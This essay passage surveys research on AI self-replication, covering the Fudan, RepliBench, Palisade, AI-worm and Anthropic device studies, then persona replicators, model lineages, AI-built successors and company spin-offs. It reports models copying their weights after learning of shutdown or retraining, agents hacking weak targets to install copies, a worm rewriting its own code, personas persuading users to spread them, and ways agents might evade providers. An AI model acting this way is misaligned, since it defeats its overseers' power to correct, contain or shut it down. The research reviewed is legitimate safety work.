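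The models that are easiest to copy are generally the least able to copy themselves. Saxton's model passed six of eight simple checks, but it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices.

Access to the weights matters as much as their size. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen family. The developers of closed models, such as Claude and GPT, keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. An agent that runs on a closed model can copy its agent software, but the original and the copy will both depend on the developer's servers.

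### The first complete copies

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete copies in December 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B set up a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine of ten. Both are open-weight models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) then reported tests of 32 models, again with ten trials each. The group chose mainly open-weight models because a copy of an agent that relied on OpenAI's server would stop if OpenAI switched the server off.

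The "other computer" in this study was an isolated environment on the same physical server. The original AI had seven of the server's eight GPUs, and the researchers reserved one for the copy. Their instruction began "Replicate yourself as a new running instance" and included the address and login details for obtaining the new environment. It did not list the steps, so the AI had to find its own files, move them, and get the model and the agent software running. The files included ready-made scripts for starting the model, but the researchers had deliberately left some necessary programs off the installation list, and the AI had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy's model and agent software were both running and the copy answered a greeting. The time limit was two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for the rest.

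Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded in seven of ten trials. With so few trials, their true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. A Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general test of ability, tended to copy themselves more often (the correlation was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. Pan and colleagues also tried targets with missing software, restricted network access or too little disk space, and some of those attempts succeeded.

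These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models could complete only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies' agent software had not brought out the models' full ability. The tasks also differed. The companies had asked their models to obtain resources and install Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, whereas the Fudan models already had their own files and a computer to use.

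*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of the process but tests each part separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, fall into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's control, installing them on new hardware, and keeping them running for a long time. Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, but that the models succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly. For example, the models often rented computers successfully but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running.

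The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. This is less impressive than it may sound. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which passes 50% when p is only about 6.7%. A complete copy also requires all the steps in a row. Five steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. On the other hand, an agent that can retry a failed step will do better than this, and the Fudan models regularly recovered from errors along the way.

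### When nobody asks for a copy

In most of these trials, researchers had told the AI to copy itself. Air and colleagues distinguish the capability to self-copy from propensity, meaning whether an AI would try to do so without being told to. Pan and colleagues tested propensity in one scenario by giving the AI an unrelated task. While doing it, the AI came across signs that people intended to shut it down. In some trials it then copied itself, although the instructions had not mentioned copying.

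In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues published *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a study of AI agents in charge of a cluster, a group of computers on which software can start and stop copies of programs. They report that more than half of the models tried to replicate when the work put them under pressure. Operators routinely start extra copies of a program to handle extra demand, so some of these attempts may reflect bad judgement about resources rather than an aim to spread. The difference might not matter much to an operator with runaway copies. But the researchers had given the agents control of the cluster.

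Air and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2024 in which models tried to move their own weights. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes attempted this after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

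In all these cases the researchers had given the models a reason to copy themselves and an easy way to do it. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The evidence so far suggests that models may copy themselves in particular situations, but it doesn't show a lasting tendency to do so.

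### Copies that have to break in

Pan and colleagues gave their models the login details for the target. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, instead required the AI to break in. Each main test used a starting machine and a target machine that ran a website with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers gave the AI a single instruction to gain access to the target and set up a full copy of the model and its agent software there. The instruction named the target but not the flaw, and nobody intervened afterwards.

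The open-weight models had to install copies of themselves on another computer. The closed models, Claude and GPT, had no access to their own weights, so they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had put on the starting machine.

| Model in charge | Model it had to install | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
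| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

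The highest rate for a model that copied itself is 33%, by Qwen3.6-27B, or 27% if refusals count as failures. The highest figure overall, 81%, is for Claude Opus 4.6, which installed a different company's model, and it is doubtful whether that counts as reproduction. Air and colleagues use the closed models to estimate what open-weight models may achieve as they improve.

Installing the model was often harder than breaking into the target computer. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but only six ended with a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 30 of 47 runs and produced nine copies. Many of the failures happened when one agent had to hand the installation over to another, or when a file transfer took too long. Better agent software might fix these problems without changing the model.

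Reproduction can continue past one generation only if the copies can also copy themselves. Air and colleagues saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and started each one against a new target with a different flaw. Leaving out refusals, 10 of 114 runs succeeded in the second generation and 6 of 94 in the third. At those rates, a copy would need an average of about 11 attempts to produce one successor in the second generation and about 16 in the third. The population would grow only if copies averaged more than one successor each before somebody stopped them.

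In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one instruction. It copied itself to the American machine, that copy copied itself to the Finnish machine, and a third copy reached India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had configured each machine so that the same instruction would lead to the next target, so the copies did not have to search for one. One successful chain is not enough to estimate how often such chains would fail.

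### Weak targets and large files

Critics of the Palisade experiments say that the files were large and the targets weak. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much hardware to feasibly spread this way. Watkins is more worried about criminals using AI to speed up ordinary attacks.

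Air and colleagues accept that a copying agent produces visible signs, including large transfers and busy GPUs, but reply that both are normal in places that run AI models, which are also the places with suitable hardware. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. The researchers also expect capable models to keep getting smaller. These replies are reasonable for a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which needs one GPU, but do little to answer the point about Mythos. The owner of an expensive GPU may still find it hard to overlook a copy that keeps the GPU busy for weeks.

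The targets were weak. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences that a well-run company would have, and each stored login details in a place where real websites rarely keep them. Air and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that they mainly wanted to study what happens after a break-in, and that other research shows AI getting better at hacking. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding computers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. They did not test this. A self-copying AI needs GPUs that it cannot make itself, just as the proposed lunar factories needed some parts from Earth.

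Air and colleagues note that developers have meanwhile given the risk of autonomous replication less formal weight. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version of its safety policy no longer lists it as one. OpenAI moved it into a research category that does not delay model releases.

### A worm that brings its own model

The worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 could spread to computers without GPUs. It used an open-weight model from 2025 for its reasoning, which was small enough to run on one GPU. The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers released the worm from one machine, without giving it information about the network's layout or the machines' flaws, and let it run for seven days without intervening. They repeated this 15 times.

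On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Its lines of descent averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest reached seven. Steady growth from one machine to about 20 in a week would mean doubling roughly every day and a half, though growth must slow as a small network fills up. The worm also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. A conventional worm would have needed a person to add attacks for those flaws.

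When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the language model there. On other machines it installed only the agent software, which sent requests to a machine that had the model. These smaller copies resemble the hepatitis D virus, which cannot complete its life cycle without hepatitis B. The worm could survive the loss of some GPU machines, because its copies could use the others, but it would have stopped working if it lost them all.

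Guan and colleagues supplied the starting machine and wrote elaborate agent software that divided the work into eight phases. Three of these were for replication, so they built in the goal of spreading. At first, the reasoning ran on GPU machines outside the network, which stood in for computers that the worm had supposedly taken over earlier. Every machine in the network had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defences. Real networks mix vulnerable machines with secure ones, so 61.8% is not a forecast of how far such a worm would spread in a company.

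The researchers withheld details that might help criminals and did not design the worm to hide. They also enforced the test network's boundaries from outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them. This proved sensible, because the agent several times rewrote some of its own code after a failed attempt.

### Small models on cheap devices

Two researchers at Anthropic asked whether an AI could do without data-centre hardware altogether. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published three main results on 12 October 2026:

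- A model with 9 billion parameters managed to get a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware that they tried.
- They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it.
- In a simulated network of eight Android devices, they told an AI worm on one device to spread to the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials.

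The TV boxes produced only 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double its numbers. Even so, a population that doubled every three days would grow a thousandfold in a month and a millionfold in two, if it never ran out of vulnerable devices. Zhou and Freeman argue that people would struggle to stop it, because switching off any one device would leave the others running.

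GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

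Small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes let copies pass on what they had learned without any change to the model's weights.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux software project, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs, the researchers had told them to spread, and the simulated devices required no login. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo. The business professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and called the work a reminder to watch for thresholds in ability.

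Zhou and Freeman had already said that the missing login makes their success rate an upper bound and, as Saxton notes, wrote "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". If the concern is misuse, it also matters less that the researchers gave the order, since a criminal could give the same one. The more serious limitation is that the simulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2. That model directed the copying from a separate server, so the models it set up on the devices must have been smaller. In the Palisade tests, too, Claude did the copying but a different model ended up on the new machine. The TV boxes did run a fairly capable model without a data centre, but the researchers had bought and connected them.

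Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. Worms have infected cheap devices before, but Zhou and Freeman argue that a language model would let a worm deal with unfamiliar devices by itself.

### Who supplied what

Palisade's chain of copies across four rented machines comes closest to reproduction without human help, because each copy contained the whole model and made the next copy without further instructions. The five kinds of help were divided as follows.

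| Kind of help | Who supplied it in the four-machine chain |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Alibaba trained the weights, and programmers wrote the agent software. Each copy passed both on to the next. |
| Builder | The parent copy, using the operating system already on the target |
| Parts and energy | Three cloud companies supplied the machines and the electricity. Palisade rented the machines. |
| Decision to copy | Palisade wrote the goal once. Each copy passed it on with the other files. |
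| Upkeep afterwards | The cloud companies, until Palisade ended the experiment |

People supplied the goal only at the start. Each copy then inherited it, much as the tape in von Neumann's machine passes from parent to offspring.

Each new copy of the AI needed another computer that people had built, connected and powered. The number of computers stayed at four while the AI multiplied. Upkeep hardly mattered because the run lasted less than three hours. Air and colleagues put the price of a suitable GPU at $1–2 an hour, so running one copy for a year would cost about $9,000 to $18,000. Someone would have to pay this knowingly, unless the copy ran on a stolen machine whose owner paid the bill without noticing.

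## When an AI is copied, what is the offspring?

The copies in Palisade's four-machine chain were complete, so the offspring was easy to identify. But the parts of an AI are often separated. Someone can copy an agent's memory files without its model, or continue a conversation with a different model. Whether the AI has reproduced itself in these cases depends on which parts count as the AI.

### Four candidates

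A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, named four things that an AI's "self" could be: its weights, a character, a single conversation, or a whole system of model, tools, prompts and memory. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a list of six that also includes "collective" and "lineage".

Copying weights is more exact than any biological reproduction. The new file can match the old one in every digit, whereas a dividing human cell usually introduces a mutation or two. Developers often publish deliberately inexact copies, called quantised versions, which store each number less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware.

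An agent's files are just as easy to duplicate, but the result depends on which ones someone copies. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, keeps an agent's personality, instructions and notes in one folder. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, past conversations and login credentials are stored elsewhere, and users must copy the conversations separately. A copy of the folder alone would have its parent's notes but not access to its parent's accounts. Moving the agent to different software can change it further. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* explains that Hermes, another agent program, imports the personality file unchanged but splits the memory files into entries, merges them with any it already has and removes duplicates.

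A character is harder to copy exactly, because it comes from the model's training as well as the prompt. The same prompt can produce a different character in another model. One LessWrong commenter observed that Claude has a fairly narrow range of characters whatever the prompt.

Some philosophers identify an AI mainly by its conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even if several computers handle it. Pasting a whole conversation into a second window creates two conversations with the same past, which soon diverge because models usually choose their words partly at random. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where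 is the Mind?*, defend a similar view, on which changing the model ends the entity even if the conversation seems to continue, so a true copy would need the same model.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends an opposing view, which Keeling and Street (2026) discuss. He argues that because several models may help to produce one conversation, there is no single lasting mind behind it. This dispute doesn't settle whether a conversation can reproduce, since viruses reproduce without minds.

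| What somebody copies | What the copy is | How exact it is | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A second file of the same numbers | Identical, unless compressed | Hardware, a program to run the model, and agent software if it is to act |
| Agent software and memory files | An agent with the same instructions and notes | Identical files, but behaviour varies with the model | A model, a computer and login details |
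| Character | A conversation or agent with a similar manner | Approximate, especially in a different model | A model that can produce the character |
| Conversation | A second conversation with the same past | Identical at first, then increasingly different | The same model and a computer to run it |

### Agents that carry only a few files

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that an AI agent could spread without copying a model. An OpenClaw agent's behaviour depends on a handful of text files. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, one of these files, SOUL.md, contains the agent's personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. The files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, whereas Palisade's Qwen3.5-122B had to move about 2.4 million times as much. Anyone can download the rest of the software for free,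 and the agent can reason by sending requests to a model on a company's servers.

The post gives a harmless example:

1. Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers.
2. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server.
3. BobClaw downloads OpenClaw to the server, adds its own personality files and starts the new agent.

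Here Alice gave the order and her account paid for the server. The post focuses more on agents whose owners have stopped watching them, or that run on networks no one person controls. Such an agent might start on a free hosting service, but it would probably need money eventually, which it could get by working, asking for donations or running scams. Some agents have already earned money in experiments, but many others failed, and the post warns that hype is hard to separate from fact.

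These agents could also evolve. An agent can mutate by adding a line to its own files, and changes that helped it spread would become more common. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expected successful agents to have many cheap offspring. Suppose an agent has one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, enough in the commenter's example to pay for 500 million tokens. It could give everything to one copy, or a hundredth to each of 100 copies. Each of the 100 would have only 5 million tokens to become self-supporting, but if a thief emptied one wallet, the other 99 copies would still have their money.

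Other commenters doubted that this would happen soon. One, who used an OpenClaw agent for research, said that only the best models were effective and that they were expensive to run. The agent was also so passive that half the time it would not do what its owner wanted without asking permission first. Another commenter pointed out that websites' human-verification tests still stopped most agents from opening accounts.

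The commenter with the research agent expected the first two obstacles to weaken within six to nine months, once open-weight models matched the best models of March 2026. Users can remove the training that makes open-weight models cautious. Zhou and Freeman's October experiment gives this forecast some support, because one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole copying process, though only in simulation.

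The provider's power to cut off access is a more serious obstacle. A company that recognised the agents' requests could stop all the agents that depended on its model. Hosting companies could also shut down the agents' servers, and payment companies could block their funds. According to the post, an agent can switch to another provider or disguise its requests. The author added in the discussion that one agent's traffic is hard to find because providers already process tens of trillions of tokens a day. But the author also expected providers to be able to contain the first such agents, because few companies then offered models good enough for long tasks. The author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%.

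BobClaw's copy is an offspring under the definition of a reproducer used here, because BobClaw caused a new agent to exist and BobClaw's files gave it the same personality. But those files explain only a small part of the resemblance. Both agents get their ability to reason and write from the provider's model, much as two engines get their shape from one set of drawings. If the provider replaced the model, both agents would change at the same moment, without either inheriting the change from the other. The T4 virus carries far more of its own instructions than BobClaw does, and the bacterium it infects can't cut off its service as the provider could by closing BobClaw's account.

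### Characters that users pass on

Some AI characters have apparently spread because users copied them. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern that became common in April 2025, mainly among users of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o. A user would announce that an AI had "awakened". The resulting character typically wrote about spirals, consciousness and unity, and encouraged the user to publish material on its behalf.

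Some of this material could produce more such characters. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chat. "Spores" are records of one character that allow it to reappear later or in a different model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of the characters started a project with the user, such as spreading these texts.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the expected kind of character. The pattern became less common in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT 4o. Users campaigned for the model's return, and OpenAI restored it within days.

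The evidence has serious limits. Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and found only a few transcripts of the original conversations. People who tried a seed and got nothing interesting had little reason to post about it. A user and an AI wrote many of the posts together, so it is hard to tell whose idea it was to spread the character.

One reader objected that Lopez had said too little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks an AI is a sentient being in trouble may spread its messages out of misguided kindness, and the reader doubted that "parasite" was a good word for this. The reader thought it would be similarly unhelpful to describe Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that the host's willingness is irrelevant, since an ant infected with the *Cordyceps* fungus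 might feel happy to spread it. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up from February 2026, says the comparison with parasites had so far been mostly descriptive and asks what it predicts.

Reproduction requires that one character caused another, which is hard to show. Lopez reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that ChatGPT 4o produced these characters without a seed. Many of them may therefore be like salt crystals, which look the same with or without a seed. An experimenter could test this by comparing chats that began with a seed to similar chats that did not. Spores are better candidates for reproduction because they can preserve a character's name and history, which another model would be unlikely to invent. In both cases, the user does the copying, as growers do for the Cavendish banana, and the model supplies most of the abilities.

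### When a model installs a different one

When Claude set up Qwen on new machines in Palisade's tests, the new model got its abilities from Qwen's weights, so Qwen was its parent. Claude built the copy, as a bacterium builds copies of a virus that infects it. A slightly different Claude would have installed the same model. Claude and the new model are the same kind of thing only in the broad sense that both are language models, and the new model's particular features did not come from Claude.

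The same problem can arise when a model installs a copy of itself. Air and colleagues report that the AI copied the weights from the starting machine in most successful runs, but in some it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The two methods normally produce identical files. But if somebody had altered the original model's weights before the test, only a direct copy would inherit the change. A downloaded copy is more like a sibling of the original, since both come from the file on the website, even though the original did all the work of setting it up.

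### Fine-tuned descendants

Many developers alter a model instead of copying it exactly. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) expresses this as a formula, which in simplified form is

child's weights = FT(parent's weights, new training data)

where FT is the fine-tuning process. The parent supplies the starting weights, while people usually choose the data and arrange the training. This is closer to Griesemer's definition than an exact copy is, because the child begins with what its parent had and then develops, although it inherits information rather than matter. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts fine-tuning as reproduction, along with training a model on another's output and training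 the next generation.

Hugging Face records many of these relationships. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used its data on 1.86 million models to draw family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Its 18 immediate children were five fine-tuned models and 13 quantised versions. Only two of them, both fine-tuned, had offspring. Some models have two or more parents because developers merged weights from different models, but this is much rarer.

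Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, as expected from inheritance. But siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would not produce this, because two siblings are separated by two rounds of change and a parent and child by only one. Suppose, though, that a parent supports many languages and has a restrictive licence, and that two developers each make an English-only version with a permissive licence. The siblings match each other on both features, but neither matches the parent. Laufer and colleagues found changes of this kind across the site. Licences differed between parent and child in about 15% of cases and tasks in 23%, and for any two options, most changes between them went in the same direction.

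These figures come from the labels and descriptions that developers attach to their models, rather than from the weights. A licence can change when the model doesn't, and a description can be wrong. The trees are therefore good evidence of what developers do with models, but weaker evidence of how similar the models' abilities are.

A trait closer to ability is whether a model can handle images as well as text. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data to compare parents with their fine-tuned children:

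| Parent | Fine-tuned children | Children labelled as handling images and text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text | 22,928 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Handles images and text | 1,526 | 1,005 | 65.9% |

Biologists measure heritability as the slope of offspring traits against parent traits. For a trait that is either present or absent, such as handling images, this slope is the share of offspring with the trait when the parent has it, minus the share when the parent lacks it. Here the difference is about 0.66, so the trait is strongly inherited, though developers who want a model for images will naturally start with one that already handles them. Some ancestors are also missing from the records. About 60% of the models that handle images have no recorded parent, yet Cebrian notes that many such models reuse an existing text model.

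Some models have far more descendants than others. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), the Qwen family's share of new fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This is reproductive success in the ordinary sense, although developers made the adapted models.

### Descendants that learn from another model's output

In distillation, a "student" model trains on text written by a "teacher" model and need not receive any of the teacher's weights. The student can inherit one of the teacher's traits even from data with no mention of it, an effect called subliminal learning.

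Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one such trait for ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and asked it to continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. Each student then generated the numbers used to train the next. They ran three lineages this way.

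The teachers mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal, and the original model never did. The first students mentioned owls 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1%, an average relative fall of about 10% per generation after the large initial drop. The tenth generation stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the model's standard opening instruction, but measurements inside the model still showed a shift towards the teachers' preference.

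These lineages were not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because a large share of their answers passed the filter, and another teacher wrote so much text that its lineage failed. Earlier experiments suggest that teacher and student usually have to start from the same model, or from models that behave very similarly, for the effect to occur. The training method may also matter. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* adjusted only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on this technique, and in its experiments the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights.

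Which model counts as the student's parent depends on the definition. Under a digital version of Griesemer's definition, the parent is the original model, because the student begins with that model's weights. Under Godfrey-Smith's causal test, the teacher also has a role, since the student likes owls only because the teacher did. It seems best to say that the student has two parents and inherits much more from the original model than from the teacher.

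*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) investigates whether Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, can replicate by teaching its child, and what the drawbacks are. It uses small models because rebuilding them in every generation takes little compute. People did not have to write the lessons, but they still ran the training.

### Building a successor

An AI can also help to create a better model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In a test of optimising a small model's training code, Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

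Claude has also carried out research with little human direction. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

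According to Anthropic, people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. That advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic examined 129 points where a researcher had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, and it asked Claude what to do next at each one. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The researchers had chosen poorly in every case, so the figures do not show that Claude has better judgement overall. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* quotes Anthropic's prediction that each version of Claude could eventually build the next without people.

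Writing code for a successor does not by itself make a model its parent. If another capable programmer had written equally good code, the new model might have turned out much the same, just as a child does not inherit the midwife's features. The case is stronger if the old model writes or grades the training data, because its habits can then pass to the new one. The successor can count as offspring even though it is meant to differ from its predecessor. But Anthropic's staff still choose the goals and decide whether to train a successor. On Butler's account of the steam engine, which fits this case fairly well, the parent of a new Claude is the whole organisation that makes it. Earlier Claudes do a growing share of that organisation's work.

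## Do companies have offspring?

If the parent of a new Claude is the whole organisation that makes it, organisations might also be the parents of other organisations. Business language suggests as much, since it is full of parent companies and sister companies. But one organisation can give rise to another in at least four ways:

- **A corporate spin-off** separates part of an existing company, usually by giving shares in the new company to the parent's shareholders.
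- **An employee start-up** is a new company founded by people who leave an existing firm in the same industry. The old employer normally owns none of it.
- **A new branch or franchise** repeats an existing business in another place. The company owns its branches, while a franchise belongs to somebody else, who pays to use the company's name and methods.
- **A new subsidiary** is a separate company in law, but the parent controls it, usually by owning most of its shares.

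Researchers often call employee start-ups "spinoffs" or "spin-outs", so a study of spinoffs may have nothing to do with corporate spin-offs.

### How Hewlett-Packard divided

Hewlett-Packard (HP) began in 1939 as a maker of electronic test instruments. By the late 1990s, most of its sales came from computers and printers. In 1999 its board decided to spin off the instruments business, along with medical equipment and some electronic components, as a new company called Agilent Technologies. Agilent sold about 16% of its shares to the public that November, and HP gave the rest to its own shareholders in June 2000.

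More than 40,000 employees moved from HP to Agilent, with their factories, products and customers. The two companies licensed patents to each other. Most of the staff kept doing the same work with the same colleagues, so their ways of working passed to the new company almost intact. Agilent advertised with the slogan "Innovating the HP Way". HP kept its name but lost businesses with about $8 billion in yearly sales, including the one it had started with.

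When HP spun off Agilent in 1999, HP was legally the parent, but Agilent had the better claim to be the original business because it took the electronic instruments business that HP had started with. It is similarly unclear which half is the parent when a bacterium divides into two similar halves. Agilent spun off its electronic instruments business as Keysight in 2014, and HP split into HP Inc. and Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2015, so one company had become four in 16 years.

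These divisions increased the number of companies, as reproduction must, but not the total amount of business. They also had no bottleneck, a stage at which the new company is very small. Agilent began with tens of thousands of people, so on Godfrey-Smith's grading it is more like half of a buffalo herd that has split than like an acorn.

### How Intel came from Fairchild

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild Semiconductor in 1968 to found Intel. Noyce had managed Fairchild's chip business and Moore had run its research laboratory. They raised $2.5 million from investors and soon hired Andrew Grove, who had worked for Moore. Intel got experienced people from Fairchild and their knowledge of chipmaking, including a method of building transistors that Fairchild's engineers were still developing. Fairchild gave it no factory, customers, contracts or name.

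The founders also rejected Fairchild's practice of developing processes in a laboratory. New processes had often got stuck between the laboratory and the factory, so Intel developed its own on the production line. Fairchild influenced this choice only as a bad example, which shows that a parent company can help to cause a trait in its offspring without passing it on.

Fairchild lost many other people in the same way. *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper, 2009) attributes 24 of 91 semiconductor start-ups to Fairchild, more than to any other firm. The next three most prolific parents in Silicon Valley were Intel, National Semiconductor and Signetics, all of which Klepper counts as Fairchild's offspring. Noyce, Moore and six colleagues had themselves left William Shockley's company to start Fairchild in 1957.

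National Semiconductor's place in this family tree is debatable because the company already existed in Connecticut when Charles Sporck, Fairchild's head of manufacturing, took over and rebuilt it in California. Klepper follows the usual practice of treating the rebuilt company as a new firm with Fairchild as its parent, which suggests that a company, unlike an animal, can acquire a new parent partway through its life.

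The four routes usually differ as follows:

| | Corporate spin-off | Employee start-up | Franchise | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A whole division | A few founders, then some former colleagues | Few, apart from visiting trainers | Managers whom the parent appoints |
| Ways of working | Nearly all of the division's | What the founders remember and want to keep | Those in the manual and the training | As many as the parent chooses |
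| Assets and contracts | Those of the division | Few or none | A licence and approved suppliers | Whatever the parent provides |
| Name | Often new | New | The parent's | Often the parent's |
| What the parent loses | The division | Skilled people, and sometimes customers | Little, and it collects fees | Little, because it keeps control |

A subsidiary may begin as only an entry in a public register. While the parent controls it, it is like a young strawberry plant still attached to its parent by a runner, and its creation can be called growth as reasonably as reproduction. Agilent was in this position for about seven months, between selling its first shares and becoming fully independent.

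### Do successful firms have successful offspring?

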